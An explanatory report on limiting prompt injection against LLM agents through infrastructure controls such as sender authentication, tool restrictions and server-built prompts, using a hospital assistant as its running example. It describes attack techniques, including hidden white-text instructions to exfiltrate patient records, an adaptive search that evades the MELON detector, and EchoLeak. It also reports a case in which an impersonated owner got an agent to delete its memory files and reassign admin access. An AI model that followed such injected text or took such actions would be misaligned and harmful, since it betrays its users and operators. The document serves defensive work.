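# Infrastructure controls that make prompt injection harder

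## What a prompt injection attack needs in order to succeed

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. An attacker writes text that the software passes to the model with the rest of its input, and the model follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction. A sentence in a document can be enough, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen password or malicious code.

How much damage that sentence does depends largely on who can write to the document, what the software can do, where data can travel, and whether anyone is watching. A defender can change all of these without changing the model.

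### What the model reads

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) as its input. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes that input as an instruction prompt, which states the task, joined end to end with the data to work on, which often comes from an outside source such as a web page. In real products, developers usually put a system prompt first, with standing instructions for the application, followed by the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software also searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the input, so the model can use information that was not in its training data.

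An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a loop in which software prompts a model, uses the output to select and run a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. A tool call is the model's request to run a function, such as reading a record or sending a message. When the model outputs a tool call for an email, ordinary software, not the model, sends the email or blocks it.

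Suppose a hospital assistant summarises referral letters and can also look up patient records and send messages. When a clinician asks for a summary of a PDF letter, the software combines the system prompt, the clinician's request and the letter's text into one input. Someone has added a line to the letter, in white type on a white page, asking for the patient's full record to be sent to an outside address. The clinician can't see this line, but the model receives it in the same stream of tokens as the clinician's request. If the model follows it, the tool call it produces has the same form as any other.

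Indirect prompt injection works through material the system reads during a task. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text into the application. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker must control. A direct attack requires only the ability to send queries, while an indirect one requires "resource control", the ability to modify something the model will later read. The victim of an indirect attack is often the application's own user, who may only have asked for a summary. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat, with no direct interface to the application.

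### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Most security engineers who encounter prompt injection reasonably think of SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types SQL into an input field, the application pastes it directly into a query, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The application first sends the database a query with gaps in it, the database works out the query's structure, and only then does the application supply values for the gaps. Those values can't change the structure, so if a visitor types a command into the name field, the database searches for that text as a name.

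*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups both attacks with buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, older flaws in which an attacker's data acts as code. Structural fixes, rather than attempts to recognise malicious input, contained those older flaws.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues against waiting for a fix equivalent to the parameterised query. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, points out that parameterised queries work because databases handle instructions and data differently. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and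 a candidate hides a line in their CV asking for approval. A database would store that line as a value, but a language model processes it as more text that bears on what should come next. Narisetty and colleagues add that SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell code from values, while an order and a description in English can consist of the same words.

Developers wrap each part of the input in tags that mark it as a system prompt, a user message or the output of a tool, and they train models to give those parts different authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful practice that creates no hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give direct evidence that this is because models identify the role of a text mostly by its style, even when the tag marks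 a different role. They built probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. When they wrapped text in the style of a user in the tag for tool output, the probes still rated it 76–88% likely to be user text across four models. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time where that confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

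Researchers have tried to build the boundary into the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a parameterised query. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and normally the same word gets the same embedding wherever it occurs. *ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle, so that the same word starts out as different numbers in a document and in an instruction. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. This small change helped, but more than a third of the attacks on the second benchmark still worked. *LTBD* (2026) trains special delimiters to mark the trusted and untrusted regions and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

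*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) argues that no defence inside a conventional model can be perfect. Its proof starts from a standard result about a classifier that must decide from the model's internal numbers alone whether a token came from a trusted source. If both answers are equally likely, the classifier's lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the numbers for trusted and untrusted tokens differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Words like "should" and "write" occur in both instructions and documents and get the same embedding in each, so TV stays below 1 and some error remains. Untrusted tokens also feed into the computation that decides on tool calls, and training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways an attacker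 can word a request.

Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap holds in the model's deeper layers, and support this assumption with measurements on one small model. Their proof shows that training cannot guarantee resistance to every rewording of an injection. It does not show that some rewording will work or how often attacks succeed, and in their own trial two small models refused all five injections. The proof also does not apply where a policy engine outside the model decides which tool calls to authorise. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) finds a similar limit for defences that process inputs before they reach the model, and recommends engineering around the failures that remain.

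The NCSC reaches a similar conclusion. David C suggests that developers treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than a kind of code injection. A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The hospital assistant can open patient records. Whoever wrote the referral letter cannot, but may use the letter to get the assistant to open them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so a designer should assume that anyone who can confuse it has direct access to every tool it can call.

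### The five attack conditions

If an attacker will eventually trick the model into misusing its authority, defenders need to know what else the attack requires. A prompt injection causes harm only if five conditions all hold.

1. The attacker can place text where the model reads it. In the hospital this means getting a letter into the referral inbox, or a note into the record, or a page into whatever collection the assistant searches. Each such route is an entry path.
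2. The model follows the text. It may ignore the hidden line, or summarise it along with the rest of the letter, and then the attack has failed.
3. The agent holds access worth misusing. An attacker who hijacks an assistant that can open one letter gains very little. More often the access is already there: Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* quotes Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, research lead at the security vendor Ox Security, saying that "the agent already has the permissions it needs".
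4. The effect or the data can get out. A stolen record has to reach the attacker by some channel, and a false entry has to reach a system that acts on it.
5. Nobody stops it in time. A clinician might decline to approve the message, or a monitoring system might cut the session off before the record leaves.

Two rules of thumb that practitioners already use cover part of this list. Under Willison's "lethal trifecta", one agent should not have private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of those properties in a session without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, who said both rules help limit damage but are not a complete defence, since researchers have shown attacks that work with only two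 of the three properties. For example, an injected line that makes the hospital assistant delete an allergy from a record needs no outside channel, which is why the fourth condition covers effects as well as data.

An attack can also do harm through the assistant's text alone. If the hidden line makes the assistant leave a symptom out of its summary, there is no suspicious tool call to block, and the attack takes effect when the clinician reads the summary and believes it. Narisetty and colleagues count this among the harms that checks on an agent's actions do not address.

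### Where each kind of defence acts

A model-level defence relies on a model to recognise or refuse injected text, whether through training, prompting or a classifier. It affects only whether the model follows the text. A filter that scans incoming letters on a separate server is also a model-level defence if the filter is a model, because an attacker can try to fool it in the same way. These defences lower the odds of a successful attack, but attackers who adapt to them still get through. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes newly hardened agents that stopped nearly all off-the-shelf injections but could still be attacked successfully on up to 10% of a set of deliberately weak tasks when attackers had about 250 tries.

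An infrastructure control is a restriction that software, networks or access rights enforce outside the model, whatever the model outputs. These controls act on the other four conditions. The hospital can accept letters only from practices it has authenticated. It can also remove the message tool from an assistant whose job is to summarise, restrict the addresses the tool can reach, or hold every outgoing record until a person approves it. None of these measures depends on the model detecting the attack. David C recommends focusing on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, rather than on trying to keep every malicious sentence away from the model.

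### What "raising the difficulty" claims

A single infrastructure control can completely block a specific action. An assistant with no way to send messages will not send one, however persuasive the letter it reads. A whole system offers a weaker guarantee, because an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another, and the controls themselves have faults. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the commands the hijacked agent needed were already on it.

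Raising the difficulty therefore means that fewer attackers can succeed, and that those who can face more effort or risk. Once the hospital authenticates its senders, a stranger with an email account can no longer carry out the attack, which leaves only people who are inside a practice or able to break into one. Attackers also risk detection when their failures leave traces. David C expects them to have to refine an injection before it works, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them early. Neither effect guarantees that every attack will fail.

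Pant and colleagues draw an analogy with how operating systems dealt with buffer overflows. Although attackers found ways past non-executable memory, randomised memory layouts and the "canary" values meant to reveal tampering, together these measures made exploitation much harder over about three decades. The analogy proves nothing about language models, but it does show that defences can be worth having even if each one sometimes fails.

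David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also accepts that a particular system may not be a good use for a language model if the remaining risk is too high.

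## How the difficulty of an attack is measured

Researchers usually measure how well a defence works by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker reaches their goal. To judge an ASR, a reader also needs to know the attacker's starting position, how many tries they had, and whether they could change their approach after a failure. Changing one of these can move the ASR from near zero to near 100% with the same model and defence.

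### Where the trial begins

Most tests begin with the injected text already in front of the model. When Anthropic tested its Claude models as browser agents in July 2026, it picked 129 web environments in which the model was certain to see the attack. In an earlier version of the test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that a model came across, because models take different routes through a website and some meet more injections than others, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's published report on the model's tests). With Anthropic's improved safeguards, 1.4% of the counted attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5.

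That is a fair way to compare models, but it measures success after delivery, and a real attacker starts further back. If the agent has access worth misusing, the chance of harm is the product of the chances that the other four attack conditions hold, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones did:

P(harm) = P(text reaches the model) × P(model follows it) × P(action or data gets through) × P(nobody stops it)

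Suppose that the hospital assistant follows hidden instructions in 5% of the letters that contain them, and that nothing blocks the resulting action. If anyone can email a letter to the referral inbox, each malicious letter has a 5% chance of succeeding. If the hospital authenticates senders and only one forged letter in a hundred gets through, the chance falls to 0.05%. A benchmark that puts the letter straight into the model's input gives both hospitals the same 5% score because it bypasses sender authentication.

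The hospital could also misread a low attack success rate measured from outside. The low rate may come entirely from the inbox rules, in which case it doesn't show what happens when someone breaks into an authenticated practice.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to measure an attack success rate (ASR) is to run a fixed set of known attacks. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work with email, calendars, chat and travel bookings, includes a standard injection template that testers can rerun against any agent. But the template predates the defence being tested, so it isn't tailored to that defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or at least sees how it responds, and adjusts the attack.

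In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. All twelve are model-level: three change the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four add a separate detector, and two rely on a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. Ten target prompt injection and two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The original papers reported near-zero attack success for most of the twelve defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

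The automated search for injections works as a loop. A language model proposes eight candidate texts at a time, and software runs them against the defended agent. A second model comments on each result and scores it from 1 to 10. The program keeps the best candidates, along with some varied ones, and gives a sample of them back to the first model to improve. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

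An attack can succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the same material. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the material rather than the user, and MELON flags it. Without any information about MELON, the search reached a 76% success rate on one model. When given a description of MELON, it soon found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's real request, and the rate rose to 95%.

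The table shows some AgentDojo results. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system still completes. Spotlighting uses delimiters to mark which text to trust, and PIGuard is a detector.

| Defence | Model | Utility | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
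| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 76% | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 0% | 71% | 110 |

With no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every scenario, but adaptive attacks succeeded in three quarters of them. PIGuard reduced the adaptive attack success rate against Gemini from 100% to 71%, but Gemini then completed only about half as many legitimate tasks. An attack success rate is close to useless without a utility figure, since a system that refuses everything has a rate of 0%.

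Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their injection. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. People collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. The most successful person among those who tried all 29 broke 75%.

In one scenario of the same contest, only 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on succeeded without a defence, and only 0.4% succeeded with MELON. The 100% figure comes from counting hundreds of people as one attacker who has to succeed only once, while the 0.4% is an average over all submissions, including those from beginners and people who submitted the same thing repeatedly. A hospital that expects a skilled and determined attacker should plan around the 100%. Per-submission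 rates are also erratic. With Spotlighting in place, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7%.

The definition of a successful attack also varies. The contest's scoring required the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, but the headline results count the attacker's task alone. In the test of StruQ, one of the training defences, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. The attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, so its score was a poor measure of the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

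Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. They don't regard a defence as truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. That is the right standard for a claim that a defence is robust, but it leaves a gap for a defender who wants to make attacks harder, because it treats an attack that costs ten dollars the same as one that costs ten thousand.

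The 90% figure also doesn't apply to infrastructure controls. The search skipped systems that fix their plan of tool calls before reading any untrusted text, since most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail against them. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested controls outside the model almost entirely on fixed attack sets, the same method that made the twelve defences look strong. They expect such controls to be harder to attack, because the attacker has to cause a harmful action that the policy allows, rather than evade a detector. One such control, Progent, held up in their own adaptive test, but the test was small.

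### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a chart of attack success rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes the values for Opus 4.5 as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. At a hundred attempts, the rates for the strongest rivals were higher, at 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 87.8% for GPT-5.1.

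These figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. Narisetty and colleagues wrongly attribute them to coding environments, for which the system card gives lower figures: 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200, with extended thinking. According to Anthropic, thousands of expert testers attacked leading models in an online arena, and Gray Swan built the benchmark from the attacks that also worked on models other than the original target. One version covers only indirect injections, and another adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The launch chart's title, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could describe either version.

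With *p* at 4.7%, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% after ten attempts, near the measured 33.6%, and 99% after a hundred, far above the measured 63.0%. The attempts therefore can't be independent with the same chance of success against every target, probably because some targets resist persistently. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%, the success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones. Three data points can't prove that split, and attacks on some of the 37% might succeed on the thousandth attempt. But the close match does suggest that a hundred more attempts of the same kind would gain the attacker little.

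The same pattern appears in newer tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, uses a replacement benchmark of 1,130 indirect injections across 28 scenarios, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. The table compares the measured rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent. The expected rates are calculated from the single-attempt rates, except for Opus 5 in coding, where the average over all attempts is used.

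| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, launch chart | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, launch chart | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

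Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company on the 2026 benchmark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% after fifteen attempts. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which was comparing its own product with its competitors'. It tested Claude without extra safeguards and tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.

In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), and those successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). The rate per attempt matters to an attacker who sends one poisoned document to thousands of organisations, and to anyone estimating how many of those organisations will be harmed. For an attacker who keeps trying against a single target, such as one hospital, the rate per scenario matters more.

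Both rates depend on the attacker used in the test. In November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0% success rate in computer use, where a model operates a graphical desktop, even after 200 attempts. The test could no longer separate good models from better ones, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger version of its attack tool. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Opus 4.6 that the stronger tool succeeded against the same Opus 4.5 model 28.0% of the time on the first attempt and in 78.6% of scenarios after 200. Opus 4.6 did no better after 200 attempts, although its rate at one attempt was lower, at 17.8%.

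Even in a good test, a result of zero therefore doesn't prove that no scenario is vulnerable. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. If the true share of vulnerable scenarios were 2.3%, a test of 129 scenarios would still find none about one time in twenty.

Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real deployments than in its tests. Its testers optimise directly against the test scenarios and get many tries, and real attackers usually have neither advantage. The February computer-use test also used a simplified setting in which the model could always discover the injections. Anthropic's expectation is plausible, but the size of the difference is unknown.

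### Queries, hours and money

Counting queries comes closer to measuring effort. Nasr and colleagues found that adding PIGuard to an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46. That median leaves out every scenario the search failed to break, so it understates the difference. A fairer summary would be that PIGuard stopped the search in 29% of scenarios, and in the rest the attacker typically needed a few dozen more queries.

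When a system limits how fast someone can use it, the number of queries an attack needs determines how long the attack takes. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends estimating that number and calculating the delay the limit would cause. In its example, an attack that takes 10,000 interactions at one a minute lasts about 167 hours, or roughly a week, which may be long enough for a monitoring team to notice. Prompt injection seems to need far fewer queries. At one query a minute, the 58 queries that the search typically needed against undefended GPT-5 Mini take less than an hour, and the 110 needed against MELON take less than two.

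The pace of the surrounding work may matter more than a technical limit. If the hospital assistant reads one letter a day from each practice, 58 attempts through one practice take about two months, and each leaves a letter behind. An attacker who can rehearse elsewhere, by buying the same product or using a similar model, avoids this delay. OWASP's advice on limiting access makes an exception for this case. Anthropic's coding test shows that rehearsal is realistic, because its attacker trained on earlier models before attacking the new ones.

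The price of an attack is harder to find. The contest's organisers paid out $20,000 for 40 challenges, about $500 each, and contestants beat all of them. That total excludes the unpaid hours of entrants who won nothing. The shortest successful injection in each challenge earned $200. These figures give a rough idea of the cost of hiring a crowd, but an attacker with one skilled friend may pay far less. Tester hours would be a better unit, but none of these tests reports them.

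### Scoring what an attack requires

Security teams have long rated flaws by what an attacker needs in order to exploit them. The most widely used scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a short list of ratings into a score from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has five ratings that concern difficulty:

- **Attack vector** is how close the attacker has to be, from anywhere on the network to physical contact with the machine. An emailed referral letter is a network attack.
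- **Attack complexity** is high if the attacker has to get around a protection built into the system, and otherwise low.
- **Attack requirements** are present if success depends on circumstances in the target that the attacker doesn't control, such as winning a race between two processes.
- **Privileges required** is the level of access the attacker needs beforehand: none, low or high.
- **User interaction** is none, passive if a user only has to do something ordinary, or active if the user has to take a deliberate step such as dismissing a warning.

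Other ratings describe the damage, mainly the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an emailed injection extract data the assistant could read. Microsoft scored it 9.3, or "critical", under the older CVSS version 3.1, which has no rating for attack requirements and records user interaction only as none or required. The published vector, the string of ratings behind the score, is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N. The attack works over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or user interaction. Its effects reach beyond the flawed component (S:C, "scope changed"). It causes a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability.

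CVSS lets an organisation replace these ratings with ones that reflect its own controls. The scores below the first row are calculated with the version 3.1 formula for three hypothetical controls, each applied alone.

| Situation | Rating that changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As published | – | 9.3 |
| Copilot reads mail only from people with an account in the organisation | Privileges required: none → low | 8.5 |
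| A user has to approve anything that leaves | User interaction: none → required | 8.2 |
| No data can leave at all | Confidentiality loss: high → none | 5.8 |

Requiring an account lowers the score only from 9.3 to 8.5, even though for most organisations it would exclude nearly all potential attackers. Stopping data from leaving lowers the score most because it removes most of the damage, although the model is as easy to fool as before. CVSS scores rate how urgently a flaw needs attention and are not probabilities, so a score that is a tenth lower doesn't mean a tenth fewer successful attacks.

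Version 4.0 would describe EchoLeak a little better. User interaction would probably be rated passive, since someone has to ask Copilot an ordinary question before it retrieves the email. An analyst could also mark attack requirements as present, because the attacker can't control whether the model follows the text. But that rating has only two values, so models that follow injected text 4.7% and 0.2% of the time would get the same mark, as would a single model before and after an update that made it much more vulnerable.

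The privileges rating has a similar gap. It records what access the attacker holds before the attack, which in prompt injection is often none. The agent's own access affects the score only indirectly, through the damage ratings. OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that starts from a CVSS score and adds ratings for properties such as autonomy, tool use and memory. This fills part of the gap, but most of those properties concern how much harm a hijacked agent could do rather than how hard it is to hijack.

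The US non-profit MITRE has written a rubric for medical devices that uses a series of questions to help analysts choose each CVSS rating. One question is whether the affected data are relevant to diagnosis or treatment. The rubric would help a hospital see that deleting an allergy from a patient's record is a serious loss of integrity, which an analyst without clinical training might treat as one changed field. MITRE wrote the rubric for version 3 of CVSS and conventional devices, so it includes no question about how often a model follows a hidden instruction.

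Evaluators using the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying product security, measure effort more directly. They estimate an "attack potential" from five factors: the time an attack takes, the expertise it needs, the attacker's knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity, and the equipment. They assign points to each factor, and a higher total means that only a more capable attacker could succeed. Infrastructure controls fit this scheme fairly well. For example, sender authentication narrows the window of opportunity, and keeping an agent's tool list confidential raises the knowledge required.

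However, the points suit smart cards better than chat assistants. An attack that takes up to a week scores one point for time, and the total has to reach ten to leave the lowest band. The week-long delay in OWASP's example would therefore add little to the score, although it may give a monitoring team enough time to catch the attacker. Expertise is also hard to rate when the attack is a paragraph of English. Finding that paragraph may take an expert, but anyone can copy it afterwards, and Anthropic notes that a single payload on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. The first attack and the hundredth can therefore need very different ratings, even if the system hasn't changed.

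## Controlling who can put text in front of the model

Most deployed systems have several paths by which text can reach the model, and developers often open one without thinking of it as an input, for example by letting an agent save notes for later. The first step in controlling these paths is to list them all, along with the people who can change the text on each one.

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) gives such a list for an application that generates medical reports. It considers three attackers: a logged-in user who alters the data their browser sends, someone who can write in a clinical free-text field, and someone who can add to the reference collection the model consults. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) lists five paths for coding agents: a project's README, its instruction file, its skill files (reusable prompts), its source code, and the output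 of commands. The table covers the paths of deployed systems more generally.

| Entry path | Who can write to it by default |
|---|---|
| User messages | Anyone with access to the application, or every member of a shared chat channel |
| Browser or app state | The logged-in user, who can edit a request before it reaches the server |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the collection, including import programs and the outside authors whose work they copy |
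| Database fields | Staff, connected systems, and patients who fill in forms |
| Web pages | The site's operator, and anyone who can post there |
| Email | Anyone who has the address |
| Tool descriptions and results | Whoever runs the tool's server, at any time |
| Configuration and instruction files | Anyone who can edit the project, and often the agent itself |
| Stored memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it reads |

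Many of these writers never log in to the application, so its password screen does nothing to exclude them.

### How common planted instructions are

The public web is the easiest entry path to measure. In April 2026, Google described a search of Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots, each covering 2–3 billion web pages. Software first looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to pick out phrases that seemed out of place on their pages, and people then checked those.

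Most of the injections were pranks, requests to add context to a summary, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make an agent delete its user's files. Google saw few signs of the advanced techniques published by researchers. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no page counts, so the growth may have started from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint published their own real-world evidence in the same week.

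*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections among 1.2 billion addresses, roughly half of the October 2025 archive. The injections were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. The researchers searched only for 3,963 known phrasings, so the true number is probably higher. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the injections worked up to 8% of the time on smaller models that received the page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the input kept the page's structure.

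An agent that browses ordinary pages will therefore rarely encounter an injection, and will usually ignore the ones it does encounter. This is little evidence about the risk to a particular hospital, because someone targeting that hospital would choose a channel it is sure to read, such as its referral inbox, and neither study covered private inboxes.

### Building prompts on the server

In some applications, the browser assembles part of the prompt, such as a patient's details or the instructions for a report, and sends it to the server, which passes it to the model. A user can intercept the browser's request and replace the text with a tool such as Burp Suite, which security testers use to inspect and edit web traffic. The application's forms can't prevent this, because the user changes the text after the browser sends it.

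The fix is to stop accepting prompt text from the browser. The browser sends only a record number and the name of a task. The server checks who the user is and whether they may open that record, reads the fields from the database, and inserts them into its stored template. Someone who edits the request can change only the record number or the task, and the access check should reject a record they have no right to see. In Kearns's clinical test, a redesign eliminated this route of attack.

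The server has to run that check with the user's rights. Kearns's original application already had access controls in its database and its screens, but they were designed for human users, and an agent that gathers data from several places can create a way around them. If the server uses one powerful account to read records for everybody, a user who changes the record number may get another patient's data.

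Building the prompt on the server stops users from altering it by tampering with requests, but anyone who can write to the fields the server reads can still add text to it. For example, a user may be able to save a malicious instruction as a clinical note and then ask for a report. Kearns treats this as a separate attack, and a server that trusts everything in its own database has no defence against it.

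### Checking the account behind a name

Anyone can type any display name into an email or, on many chat services, into a profile. The account identifier behind the name is much harder to fake, and software can check it.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an agent relies on a display name to identify its owner. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had memory, email, command-line access and accounts on the chat service Discord. One of them took the display name of an agent's owner, "Chris". In the channel where the agent had already refused this person, it noticed that their Discord user ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory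 and configuration, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one found this gap.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a more systematic version for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Software wraps each incoming message in an "envelope" that records the sender's identity, the channel and the time. Under the agent's instructions, the model should trust only the envelope to identify the sender. This prevents someone from posing as another person simply by changing their name. Maiti still calls the layer that includes the envelope the most brittle of his four, because it depends on the model following those instructions.

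A gateway in front of the model can decide whose messages to accept. Before the model reads a message, the gateway looks up the sender's account identifier and either drops the message or opens a session with only that sender's rights. Because the model doesn't perform this check, an attacker can't bypass it by manipulating the model.

Account checks exclude strangers and impersonators, but not people with genuine accounts or anyone who has stolen one. They also don't establish who wrote the material a sender passes on. When a practice that the hospital has authenticated forwards a patient's PDF, the check confirms which practice sent it, but the patient or someone the patient has never met may have written the hidden line inside.

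### Restricting knowledge bases and sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program usually copies documents from shared drives, internal sites or outside publishers into a searchable collection. Kearns warns that the collection may not follow the same access rules as the application's main database. For example, a guideline that only two pharmacists can edit at its source may end up in a collection that a whole department can edit.

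The hospital can give the assistant read-only access to the index, so that a hijacked assistant cannot plant text for its next session. A separate import account writes to the index, and a named editor approves each new document before the assistant can retrieve it. For every change, the system logs the account, the time and the previous version. If staff discover a malicious entry, they can use the log to find and remove everything else that came from the same account, although the log doesn't block malicious entries.

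These measures exclude ordinary users and outsiders with no write access. Kearns assumes an attacker would be an insider or come in through a compromised import program, and both could still add text. An approving editor could catch some of that text, but would see only what the page displays on screen, so the approval step needs to show the extracted text that the model will receive.

A system can further limit who reaches the model by searching only the collections that a task requires and fetching web pages only from an approved list of sites. According to Khodayari and colleagues, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections in the web archive. A list of trusted sites would exclude most of those operators. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content, such as job advertisements, to someone else's platform, and 1.8% came from users' comments. The contributed content was on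 only 25 sites, so approving one large platform can admit thousands of unknown writers. For such platforms, the system needs to approve individual accounts or sections.

The fetching program can also discard parts of a page that no reader would see. About 70% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found were in places such as comments in the page's code, metadata and HTTP headers (technical lines a server sends with a page). Dropping these would not remove white text on a white background, which is part of the page body. Flattening everything into plain text is not safe either, because models followed injections more often when the page was plain text. It is probably better to remove the hidden parts and keep the structure of the rest.

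### Pinning tool definitions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs the tool accepts. The agent's software puts these into the model's input so the model can choose a tool. The server's operator therefore writes part of the prompt, and the user may never see that part.

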